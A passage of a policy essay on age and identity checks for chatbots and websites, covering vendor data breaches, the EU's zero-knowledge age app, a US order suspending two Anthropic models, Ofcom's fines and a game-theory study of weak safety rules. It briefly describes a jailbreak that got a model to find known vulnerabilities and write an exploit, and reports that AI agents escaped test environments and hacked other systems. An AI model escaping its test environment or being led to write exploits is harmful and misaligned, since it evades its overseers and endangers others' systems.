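Researchers could repeat Brown, Davis and Pope's study with chatbots. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and most of California's duties follow on 1 July, so for six months teenagers in New York will have protections that teenagers in California mostly lack. Many other states will have neither law. A panel of tracked devices could record which chatbots people use before and after each date. It would need to record each device's true location and keep working when a VPN is on. It would also need to cover phone apps, private browsing, foreign chatbots and models that run on the device. This would give estimates of *c*, *b* and *d*.

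The panel would have to be large and include teenagers, with their parents' consent. Suppose 8% of teenagers use a companion chatbot in a given month, matching the share who visited pornography sites in Ofcom's study. Researchers would need about 2,500 teenagers in each of the two groups they compare to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 6%. Ofcom's study had 701 children in total. The tracking should also last much longer than eight weeks, since an attachment to a chatbot may take months to form or fade.

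Researchers can't measure *q* from hours of use. They could instead open test accounts that pose as 14-year-olds on the services teenagers leave and on those they move to, hold the same long conversations on each, and compare how the chatbots respond to talk of self-harm or sex. If the unguarded services were only slightly worse, displacement would do little added harm.

A company could measure part of this itself by randomly choosing which users of doubtful age must prove it this month and which next month, then comparing how many in each group pass, leave or come back under a new account. The difference between the groups would show how many people the check drove away, though not where they went. No company has published that number for a chatbot.

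None of this would work for criminals, who won't join a panel. Their *b* and *d* have to come from investigated break-ins, which leave out attackers who gave up after a refusal. This evidence will therefore tend to make filters look less useful than they are.

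## What each control learns about its users

Some people refuse a control because of what it asks them to reveal, so the information it requires affects how well it works as well as how much it intrudes. Controls at the four places differ widely in how much they require users to reveal.

| Control | What the operator has to receive | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard in the weights | Nothing about the user | Nobody |
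| Filters and monitoring at the service | Conversations and the account's history | The host |
| Age signal from a device | A birth date at setup, from which apps get an age bracket | The operating system's maker and each app's developer |
| Age check | A face, a document or an existing record | The service or a vendor |
| Identity check | A document and often a live selfie | A vendor, with access for the service |

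An age signal reveals very little about who a user is. There are roughly 4 million American children of each age, so a full birth date narrows a 14-year-old down to about 11,000 people, while California's bracket of 13 to 15 leaves about 12 million, too many for a developer to identify a child from the bracket alone. But every developer who receives the signal learns that the user is a child, including developers who want to sell things to children.

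### Conversations and documents

A hosted model has to receive a request to answer it, so a filter that checks the text and keeps nothing adds little to what the host already learns. Monitoring starts to reduce users' privacy when the host stores conversations, lets staff read them or passes them on.

In the earlier example of a million requests, a classifier blocked 19 harmful ones and about 500 innocent ones. If employees read every blocked request, they would read about 26 innocent ones for each harmful one, including some from people asking about their own illnesses. A company can also be forced to keep conversations it promised to delete. In May 2025, a US court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted. The order stopped applying to new conversations that September.

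An identity document reveals much less about a person's life than their conversations with an AI do, but a thief can use the name, birth date and face on it to open accounts. The owner can't easily replace these details, which stay much the same for decades. A stolen conversation may reveal an affair, a diagnosis or thoughts of suicide. It is harder to use against anyone if the thief doesn't know who wrote it, though people often identify themselves by mentioning an employer or a street.

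Linking users' identities to their conversations removes the protection of keeping them separate. A companion chatbot that checks identity could store months of a teenager's private conversations under their real name. A verified security researcher's record might list unfixed flaws in an employer's network, which would be useful to a spy.

Companies can keep the records apart. Anthropic leaves ID images and selfies with its vendor, Persona, and doesn't copy them to its own systems. It can view them through Persona's platform, for instance when a user appeals, so there must be some way to match a document to an account. A thief would probably have to break into both companies to get both kinds of record, but a court could order each company to hand over its part. Anthropic says it will share identity data where the law requires it.

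Age inference also reduces users' privacy, although they don't upload anything. Most of the social media services that use it told Ofcom that requiring documents would have meant collecting far more data from young users. But to infer age, a service has to profile everybody's behaviour. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, doesn't currently consider profiling an effective way to keep under-age users out of an unsuitable service. Where profiling is ineffective, users give up some privacy for little protection of children.

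### Three incidents at identity vendors

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs (The Record, *Discord says 70,000 users had government IDs exposed in third-party breach*). The hackers gave different numbers, which Discord called false and part of an extortion attempt.

A contractor, 5CA, had used the photographs to review appeals about users' ages. A trade body for age-check companies, which has an interest in blaming somebody else, told Ofcom that the contractor's system wasn't designed for such sensitive data. Even if a face scan leaves no record, the people it wrongly rejects may have to send a document to a help desk. A higher challenge age can therefore increase the number of documents that somebody has to protect.

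In a separate case reported in February 2026, researchers found nearly 2,500 of Persona's files open to anyone on a server linked to a US government security programme. *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) describes these as front-end files, the part of a program that runs on the user's device. The files described 269 possible checks, including comparing faces with watchlists and searching for news that connects a person with terrorism or espionage.

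Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, replied that the same code was already on every user's device in compressed form and that clients choose which checks they need. Gioino mentions no leaked user documents, so this wasn't a breach like Discord's. Still, a person who sends Persona a selfie to prove their age can't easily find out which of the 269 checks the client ordered.

Discord, which had also briefly tried Persona, announced that identity documents held by vendors were deleted immediately in most cases. But on an archived help page, it told some British users that Persona would store their information for up to seven days. Song said Persona had deleted it immediately.

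A much larger breach came to light on 1 September 2026. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the journalist Brian Krebs's site, reported that a criminal service was selling scans of over 153 million US and Canadian driving licences. With their permission, Krebs searched the service for friends and relatives and found nine of them. The times on their scans matched trips they had taken. Several of them had rented cars from Hertz, and another man whose licence was on sale had shown it at a cannabis shop. Both businesses were among the published customers of the verification company IDScan.net.

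Three days later, IDScan confirmed a breach on a web page that it had told search engines not to list (Smalley, 2026, *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*). The company's breach filing lists 13 million people (Gonzales, 2026, *IDScan Breach Filing*), far fewer than the 153 million scans on offer. Repeat scans probably explain part of the gap, since a regular customer may show the same licence many times. But they would explain all of it only if each person had been scanned nearly 12 times on average, so the sellers may have exaggerated, or the company may not have identified everyone yet.

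The scans that Krebs traced seem to have come from shop and rental counters, so the breach isn't direct evidence about online age checks. It does show the risk of one vendor keeping documents for thousands of businesses. Larry Baldwin, a researcher at the security firm Cybera, warned that the photographs could expose people fleeing domestic violence, who can't easily change their faces. Stolen scans also weaken identity checks elsewhere. They are harder to use on Claude because Anthropic doesn't accept scans and may ask for a live selfie.

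### How long the data stays

Vendors that delete documents soon after an age check have fewer to lose. Many services told Ofcom that they kept no personal data from these checks, or as little as possible. One pornography service said its vendor kept face images and documents for up to an hour. A social media service generally kept data for 72 hours and never longer than 30 days. Another had cut its limit for photographs from seven days to three. Two services ran the whole check on the user's device and received little more than a pass or fail, the time and the method.

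These are the companies' own accounts. One social media service built its own system partly because it couldn't have verified outside vendors' claims about theirs, but its users can't verify its claims either.

The effect of a time limit is easy to estimate. If a vendor receives *n* images a day and keeps each for *T* days, somebody who copies its files once gets about *nT* images. An intruder who stays for *L* days gets about

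*n*(*T* + *L*).

The 32 services in Ofcom's sample completed about 375,000 checks a day in the second half of 2025. If one vendor had handled them all and kept an image from every check, a single theft would have yielded about 16,000 images under a one-hour retention limit, 1.1 million under a three-day limit and 11 million under a 30-day limit.

But if an intruder stays for a year, the total is about 137 million under the one-hour limit and 148 million under the 30-day limit. The people selling the IDScan data claimed to have been copying it for over a year, and their stock of licences grew by nearly 400,000 in a day. Short retention protects well against a quick theft but does very little against an intruder who stays. Processing on the user's device protects against both, because the vendor never receives the image.

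### Why people refuse checks

In an Ofcom survey, 94% of one group of former users of pornography sites gave at least one reason to do with personal data. About three-quarters did not want to share personal information with the sites, a similar share feared that nobody would protect it, and 71% did not trust the outside companies that check ages.

The 94% figure covers only people who said they would stay away because they were worried about proving their age, so it's unsurprising that nearly all of them mentioned personal data. It doesn't mean that 94% of everyone who gave up these sites did so for privacy. Personal data also concerned 96% of current users who declined to prove their age and 96% of those who had ways around the checks. People particularly want to keep their use of pornography private, so users of a homework assistant may mind proving their age less.

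Almost everyone in another Ofcom study supported stricter age checks in principle, but many worried about the security of the data. One participant refused to give passport details to an unfamiliar site.

*VPNs and the Online Safety Act* (Baker, 2025), a briefing for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, argues that most of the people downloading VPNs are adults who don't trust the age-check industry. The briefing gives no survey to support "most", though Ofcom's figures make the motive plausible. If the briefing is right, a more private check would also be more effective, because fewer adults would go around it or leave for a site without one.

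### Proving an age without giving a name

Cryptographers have long known how to separate a fact about a person from the person's name. The European Union is now trying to do this on a large scale with an age verification app, and European Commission's *Threat Model* explains how it works and how it could fail. A check takes five steps:

1. The user installs the app and proves their age once to an issuer. Biometric Update's *Breaking down the European Commission’s white label age verification app* describes a demonstration in which the phone compared a passport with a video selfie and sent neither to an outside server. A user can also rely on an identity card, a banking app that has their birth date, or a visit to a service counter.
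2. The issuer signs a batch of proofs, each stating only that the holder is over 18. The recommended batch is 30 proofs, which expire after three months at most.
3. A website that needs to check the user's age sends the app a random number for that session. The app shows the user which site is asking, and the user approves with a PIN, fingerprint or face.
4. The app replies with a proof tied to that number, so nobody can record the reply and use it again elsewhere.
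5. The website checks the issuer's signature against a public list of approved issuers. It doesn't contact the issuer, which therefore doesn't learn where the user went.

The signature could still be used to track or identify the user. It is a long number unique to each proof, so two websites that saw the same proof could tell they had the same visitor. The app therefore uses each plain proof only once. But if a website showed the signature to the issuer, the issuer might be able to look up who received it.

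A zero-knowledge proof removes this link. It convinces the website that a statement is true without revealing why. Let *K* be the issuer's public key, *m* the signed message and *s* the signature. The app proves that it holds some *m* and *s* for which

Verify(*K*, *m*, *s*) = true, and *m* states "over 18",

but it never shows *s*. The website and the issuer then have no signature to compare.

The Commission made the zero-knowledge method mandatory in August 2026 but kept plain proofs as a fallback, according to the European Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint* (2026). In April, the zero-knowledge method was ready to activate on Android but unfinished on iPhones. Seven countries, including France, Italy and Spain, are piloting the system this year. The Commission calls the app "completely anonymous", according to Tech Policy Press' *Europe’s age verification push raises privacy issues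 beyond data confidentiality*. That is a reasonable description of the zero-knowledge check but not of the fallback. As the digital rights network EDRi argues in *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns*, issuing proofs in batches makes tracking harder but not impossible.

An anonymous check adds no name to the service's records, but it doesn't make the rest of the visit anonymous. An adult who uses one on a chatbot may still have an account with an email address, a payment card and a year of conversations.

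The same methods can prove other facts. In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed a credential showing that its holder is a real person, not an AI system. An issuer would give each person only one. The holder would have a different pseudonym at each service, and services could not match these pseudonyms even if they cooperated. One way is to calculate each pseudonym from a secret number in the credential and the service's name, so that it stays the same on every visit.

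A chatbot company could then ban somebody who asks for ransomware, and recognise them if they tried to open another account, without knowing who they were. Today a host that wants to stop banned users from returning has a strong reason to ask users for their names. With several issuers, a banned person might be able to come back a few times, but not hundreds. But the company would have no name to give the police.

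### Borrowed phones, missing papers and dishonest issuers

An adult can always pass the check for a child sitting beside them. The EU app's default method tests whether the phone is near the browser that needs the proof, which makes it harder for a stranger to sell checks over the internet. A child who knows a parent's PIN can also use the parent's phone. The European Commission rates both remaining risks as medium, assuming that whoever runs the app has added the recommended protections.

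The Future of Privacy Forum's *Age Assurance v2.0* (2026) describes a stricter design that locks the credential with a key made from the owner's face. A borrowed phone and PIN would no longer be enough to use the credential, but the owner would have to scan their face every time, and a willing parent could still do that for a child. The Commission's designers rejected continuous face scanning as a disproportionate invasion of privacy.

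Anonymity also makes it harder to detect people lending their proofs to others. An issuer that can't see where its proofs are used won't notice if one adult's proofs admit half a school class. It can limit how many batches it gives each person, but 30 proofs would be enough for the whole class.

Theft is more serious if the thief takes the issuer's signing key, because they could then produce any number of valid proofs. Nobody can cancel individual proofs in the basic system, so forged ones could circulate for up to three months, though the Commission can remove the issuer from the approved list sooner. The designers accept this risk because a proof of age gives no access to money or legal rights. A credential that unlocked a model trained for hacking would need a faster way to cancel it.

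People without official documents or a suitable phone are worse off if more websites require the app. Creatives Unite's *The Commission Releases The Second Version of The Digital Age Verification Blueprint* reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation is particularly concerned about refugees, homeless people and others who lack documents. Cryptography can't help them, because without documents they can't complete the first step. The Commission did widen access in one way, by allowing phones without secure hardware, even though proofs are easier to copy from those phones.

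Users also have to trust the issuer. EDRi objects that the EU design recommends letting one organisation both issue the proofs and supply the app. A dishonest supplier could alter the app to record where people use it, even if the mathematics behind the proofs is sound. Publishing the code helps only if somebody checks that the app in the store matches it.

### The case against identity gates

The IDScan breach of stored licences is a strong argument against storing them, but a much weaker one against an age check whose data never leaves the phone. Masnick, Cushing and Bode (2026), in *data breach*, a collection of posts on the technology site Techdirt, make too broad a claim when they treat the breach as proof that "there is no safe age verification".

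A better argument for the critics is that safer checks may lead to more checks, which would be a problem even if no vendor ever lost a document. Any website can ask the EU app for a proof, because the designers chose not to make websites register. Each request reveals only one fact, so a site has little reason not to ask. Over time, adults might need a credential to read things they can now read without one, and anyone who lacks it would lose access to more of the internet. EFF argues that technology can't deliver the promised privacy without regulation and limits on aggressive verification.

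Ofcom and the ICO reply that companies must comply with both online safety and data protection law and shouldn't trade one off against the other. A check must be necessary and proportionate to the risk, and the regulators don't expect services to use methods whose risks to people's rights outweigh the benefits. The proportionality rule partly addresses the worry that checks will spread, since it should prevent a newspaper from demanding proof of age for its recipes. The regulators are right about what the law requires, but a legal duty to protect data doesn't guarantee that a contractor will do so, and some services may be unable to meet all the requirements.

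Open Rights Group's position is closer to the regulators' than to Techdirt's. It wants vendors certified to a higher privacy standard and users given a choice of methods. New York's rule applies the second idea by requiring chatbot providers to offer one method without a government ID, which helps adults who have no passport or don't want to upload one. But the alternative may well be a face scan, so some users will only be able to choose which kind of sensitive data to hand over. An anonymous credential from a bank would be better, if the state accepts it.

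### Finding out whether the cost is avoidable

The European pilots could settle much of this for age checks. An independent team could recruit volunteers whose visits it already knows, collect the records that issuers and websites hold on them, and try to match the two sets. If the team did no better than chance, including on phones that use the fallback, the claim that nobody can link visits would hold in practice. The pilots' organisers should also publish how many adults tried to get a credential and failed, and why.

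A website could test whether people would trust the anonymous check by randomly offering it to some visitors and only a document upload or face scan to others, then comparing how many finish. If far more finished the anonymous check, much of the refusal that Ofcom found would be avoidable. If the numbers were about the same, either people wouldn't believe the promise of anonymity or they would object to being asked at all, and better cryptography wouldn't change their minds.

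Checks on a user's purpose are harder to make private. An issuer could certify that someone works for an approved security firm and keep their name sealed unless a court asked for it. The host would then know less about the user, but it would still want to read their conversations with a model that writes exploits. Those conversations would often name the firm's servers, which might soon let the host identify the user.

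## Who can be made to comply

A company that collects little information about its users protects their privacy, but it may then be unable to obey a rule that treats some users differently. Anthropic had this problem in June 2026, when the US government barred foreigners from two of its models and the company shut down both models for everyone.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Fable 5 was open to the public. Mythos 5, the model underneath it, has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a US government letter, received on 12 June, that ordered the company to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign staff. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)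 reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

The order took effect immediately. Within hours, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, later explaining that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

The letter gave no details of the national security concern. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the government's side as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI. A trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work and that the order was a last resort.

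Anthropic replied that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The jailbreak had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without one. Anthropic also doubted that any company can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that recalling models over a single narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases.

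Later tests supported Anthropic's view of how dangerous the jailbreak was. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, Anthropic reviewed the findings with the government and Amazon. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the one exploit Fable 5 had written. The tests don't settle whether Anthropic should have paused the model while somebody checked the jailbreak.

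On 26 June, a second letter let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter didn't cover Fable 5. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added a filter against the reported technique and a Commerce Department centre reviewed the safeguards. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

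### A rule about nationality with no check on nationality

Anthropic's existing identity checks could not have quickly established which users the order covered. Anthropic had asked only some Claude users for documents, and it accepts driving licences, which usually don't state nationality. Checking users' locations would not have worked either, since the order covered a Canadian in Boston but not an American in Paris. Export rules also generally treat permanent residents like citizens, so even checking passports could misclassify some users.

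Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. The 32 services in Ofcom's sample together carried out 375,000 checks a day. Even at that combined rate, checking 200 million people would take about a year and a half. Anthropic could have readmitted customers as they proved their citizenship, but most would still have lost access for weeks or months.

The second letter was much easier to obey because it named organisations. Anthropic could restore a customer's access by checking whether the customer was on a list, and the exemption covered the customer's foreign employees, so nobody had to check their nationality. A government that wants to restrict a model at short notice should therefore ask what the company already knows about its users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig instead advises companies, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude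 Mythos 5*, to evaluate whether they need controls on users' nationality. If many companies adopt such controls, people may have to show a passport to use a chatbot, mainly because a government might one day order companies to restrict access by nationality.

The shutdown also showed how quickly a company can recall a hosted model. No government could recall GLM-5.2, because anyone can download its weights. Tom's Hardware notes that while Fable 5 was offline, GLM-5.2 had the top score among accessible models on a test of tasks that take several weeks. The order gave Fable 5's customers a reason to try a model that the US government can't shut down, though nobody has published a count of how many switched.

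### An order without a statute

The Commerce Department relied on export law, which lets it impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without the usual public consultation. Officials had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown identifies two stated grounds: a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence.

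It is doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Rozenshtein argues that a control on the weights alone wouldn't reach ordinary users, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. But it would reach foreign employees, including some who might be needed to repair the flaw. The government could instead argue that the model's answers contain controlled information, such as help with a cyberattack. But to justify a ban on all foreign use, it would then have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which was the point in dispute.

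Mayer Brown adds that the department treated remote use of software as outside export control in its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law didn't cover it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Anthropic obeyed within hours anyway. A company with its headquarters, staff and biggest customers in the United States can hardly wait for a court to decide whether an order is valid. This makes a hosted US model very easy to control, but a mistaken or vindictive order takes effect as fast as a justified one. Rozenshtein wants Congress to create a framework with standards and a defined process. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent statute.

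The argument for acting by letter is that a dangerous model could do a lot of harm during a long hearing. A statute could address this by allowing an emergency order that lapses after a week or two unless officials give evidence to an independent judge.

### British fines that almost nobody pays

Britain's age-check law is a test of enforcement against a large number of companies, many of them abroad. According to Ofcom, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites in the UK had age checks by June 2026, up from 41 in August 2025. Another ten blocked British visitors, leaving 26 open to anyone.

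This is good progress, but the top 100 account for little more than 20% of UK visits to adult sites, by Ofcom's count, and the rest are spread over thousands of smaller sites. (Ofcom's wider count includes some sites without pornography, such as lingerie shops.) The number of top-100 sites with checks has also fallen steadily since January, as sites without checks gained visitors and replaced them.

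By July Ofcom had opened 23 investigations into the providers of 88 adult services, and 73% of these services had introduced age checks or blocked UK visitors. Ofcom had fined seven providers between £50,000 and £1.35 million each, for a total of £4.38 million. In September it fined another provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for failing to answer a request for information. That provider's site has since added checks. In late November Ofcom fined four more companies a total of £875,000 (Ferguson, 2026, *Ofcom issues a further £875,000 of fines to four porn companies*).

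Ofcom also investigates large sites. In September it opened an investigation into whether Pornhub's provider, Aylo, was meeting its duty to keep children away from pornography, although Pornhub had introduced age checks in July 2025.

Few of the companies pay. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, gives figures for all fines under the Act, including those on other kinds of site. By 6 October, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines worth over £7 million on 11 providers. Only two had paid, and their combined £135,000 was less than 2% of the total.

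If a company has assets in Britain, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs. If it has none, Ofcom has to find the owners and their assets abroad and hope that a foreign court will recognise a British judgment. Some companies have deliberately registered in places that require little information about who owns them. Griffiths expects larger firms to be more likely to pay, and to have assets that Ofcom can pursue if they don't.

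Nearly three-quarters of the investigated services changed their behaviour, probably in part because Ofcom can ask a court for business disruption measures, which can cut a site's income from the UK or block the site there. These orders act through companies that Britain can reach, such as payment firms and internet providers. But Ofcom can get one only while the site is still breaking the rules. A site can therefore ignore the law for a year, block British visitors when Ofcom is close to acting, and leave its fine unpaid.

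Griffiths suggests closing this gap by allowing disruption orders over an unpaid fine alone, and against sites that have stopped breaking the rules but could easily start again. Ofcom also wants one order to cover copies of a site that appear under new addresses. These changes would probably help, but they would give a regulator more power over lawful websites, and users can still bypass a blocking order with a VPN.

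The 73% figure also can't measure the effect of enforcement on its own. Ofcom chose which services to investigate, giving priority to those it considered riskiest, and some might have added checks anyway.

### Six pence a check

Age checks are cheap. Among the companies that gave Ofcom usable figures, the median cost was about £0.06 a check, and none paid more than £0.30. Most of those that reported the cost of setting up an outside vendor's system put it in the tens of thousands of pounds. Ofcom concluded that direct costs were unlikely to have been a major obstacle for the companies it asked.

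Ofcom found that among popular pornography sites, about 90% of those with more traffic had age checks, compared with 25% or fewer of those with less. Fixed costs may explain part of this. If a system costs £30,000 to set up, a site with three million British visitors a month would spend a penny per visitor in the first month, while a site with 20,000 would spend £1.50.

How easily a site can comply also depends on its business model. If a check costs 6p, a free site that earns 2p in advertising from each visit and can't recognise returning users loses 4p every time it pays for one. A site with accounts can check a user once and spread the 6p over 30 visits, or 0.2p a visit. Subscription sites already have customer accounts and payment systems, so they can add a check more easily.

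For many sites, the greater cost is probably losing visitors to competitors without checks. Several companies told Ofcom that their revenue had fallen along with their traffic. Another said its revenue had held steady because the users who stayed were more active. A small site that depends on advertising is less likely to keep its revenue steady.

It also has less to fear from the regulator. Let *L* be the income a site would lose by checking ages, *C* the cost of the checks, *p* the chance that it will be fined and have to pay, and *F* the fine. If the owner cares only about money, the site will ignore the rule when

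*L* + *C* > *pF*.

Suppose the site has a one in ten chance of a £500,000 fine, and Ofcom collects 2% of the fines it imposes. The expected penalty is £1,000, far less than the cost of setting up the checks. Doubling the fine would add another £1,000. A credible threat to block the site would put far more pressure on the owner, who could lose all the income from British visitors.

The same calculation applies to someone abroad who runs a small companion chatbot on an altered open-weight model. They can ignore New York's law because they have so little to fear from the state.

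### When a weak rule makes a product less safe

Chatbot laws like New York's apply to the company that offers the chatbot, which may have built it on someone else's model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to study what happens when a rule binds only this company. The game includes a developer of a general-purpose model, a specialist that adapts the model for a particular use, and a regulator that sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.

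The developer moves first and brings the product to safety level *x*, at a cost of *x*². The specialist then raises it to *y*, at a cost of (*y* − *x*)². Safer products earn more, so the revenue is *y*. If the two companies split it equally, their profits are

developer: *y*/2 − *x*²

specialist: *y*/2 − (*y* − *x*)².

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 units of safety, because adding more would cost it more than its share of the extra revenue. The finished product has a safety level of 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

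Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.4, which is below the product's current level of 0.5. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 even if the developer does nothing, so it spends nothing on safety, and the specialist does the minimum. The product's safety falls to 0.4, the developer's profit rises to 0.2, and the specialist's profit falls to 0.04.

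| Minimum for the developer | Minimum for the specialist | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| None | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist makes the product less safe. A lower minimum has no effect, and one just above that range raises safety, but the developer leaves the specialist with no profit. Adding a minimum of 0.25 for the developer prevents the loss of safety. In the last row, stricter rules on both companies double safety and raise both companies' profits. Each company would gain if both did more, but without the rules neither can trust the other to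 do its part.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the specialist backfires however the two companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. The proof also assumes that the specialist's safety work can replace the developer's, that customers pay more for safer products, that both companies obey the regulator, and that costs rise increasingly steeply as a company does more.

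Replacement is plausible for a companion chatbot, whose operator can write instructions that make up for some of the model's weaknesses with children. It is much less plausible for dangerous biology in an open-weight model, because a filter added by a specialist doesn't affect other copies of the weights. The proof also doesn't cover an open-weight developer that gets no share of the specialist's revenue. In the proof's model, such a developer already spends nothing on safety, so a rule on the specialist can't make it spend less. Real developers may care about their reputation or the harm itself, which the proof's model leaves out.

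The result is a good reason not to set a minimum below what companies already do, and not to assume that a duty on the operator won't change the developer's behaviour. It isn't evidence that any existing law has backfired.

### Weights published abroad

Most developers of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and US officials have little direct power over them. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use these models, including Airbnb and DoorDash. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative.

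These proposals put the duty on the business that uses the model. A contractor that wants federal money has a strong reason to comply, and the government can inspect its systems. A ban like this could reduce American dependence on Chinese software, but it would not stop a criminal from running GLM-5.3 at home. It might even take a useful tool away from defenders such as Hugging Face. American open models could replace that tool, but they would also give attackers more models to choose from.

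The European Union has more direct powers over developers, at least in law. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum only for companies with turnover above €500 million.

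The EU's AI Act places fewer duties on developers who publish a model's weights under a free and open licence. They don't have to prepare some of the technical documentation that others do, or appoint a representative in the EU if they have no office there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. The exemptions don't apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open.

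The Act therefore covers the most capable open models, but its strongest remedy, an order to withdraw a model from the European market, works better against hosted ones. Such an order would cut off a hosted model for anyone without a VPN, but existing copies of an open-weight model would stay in use, so duties that apply before release matter more for open models. A Chinese developer that sells hosted access to European businesses has a reason to comply with those duties, but one that only publishes files may be as hard to fine as an offshore pornography site.

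The first reported targets are companies the Commission can easily find. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. These disclosures may have made the companies easier to investigate, which could discourage others from reporting such incidents unless the law also penalises failure to report.

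### What the Supreme Court allowed

In the United States, a state must also show that an age-check law respects the constitutional right to free speech. In June 2025, the Supreme Court voted six to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* to uphold a Texas law that requires age checks on commercial websites if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors.

The majority reasoned that states may keep such material from children, and that this power includes asking for proof of age. It considered the burden on adults incidental. Texas therefore had to show only that the law served an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The three dissenting judges accepted the aim but wanted a stricter test, requiring Texas to show that no less burdensome method would work as well.

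The ruling gives less support to age checks on chatbots. Children have no constitutional right to pornography, but they have a right to most chatbot answers about history, friendship or their health. A state could probably rely on the ruling to require age checks for an app that offers sexual roleplay, but it would need further arguments to require them for a homework assistant or for every app in a store.

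A clear legal victory doesn't guarantee that a website will comply. Nearly a year after the ruling, Brown, Davis and Pope still found no age checks on XVideos and XNXX in the American states that required them, although both sites check ages in Britain. This is probably because a British court can block them across the whole country, while an American state has to sue companies abroad and is only part of a national market. The sites may also value British visitors more than those in any one state.

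### Tests in 2027

Ofcom could measure what its investigations achieve by listing similar small sites and choosing at random which to investigate first. If, after six months, many more of the investigated sites than the others had added checks or blocked British visitors, investigations would be worth their cost even if fines went unpaid. If the proportions were similar, Ofcom would have a much stronger case for the new blocking powers it wants. It should also count how many sites return under another name.

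Researchers could use the chatbot laws in New York and California to test whether duties on operators make developers less careful. Before and after each law takes effect, they could pose as 14-year-olds and test the underlying models without any operator's instructions. To check whether the models were changing for other reasons, they could run the same comparison for a kind of harm that no new law covers. If the models got worse with children while improving on the other harm, and finished chatbots only just met the legal minimum, Laufer and colleagues' warning would look justified.

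The Commission could begin by sending the same request for safety tests to every developer whose open-weight model passes the systemic-risk threshold, including those with no office in Europe. Publishing who replied, and how long each took, would show which developers the Commission can hold to European law before it has to try to fine them.
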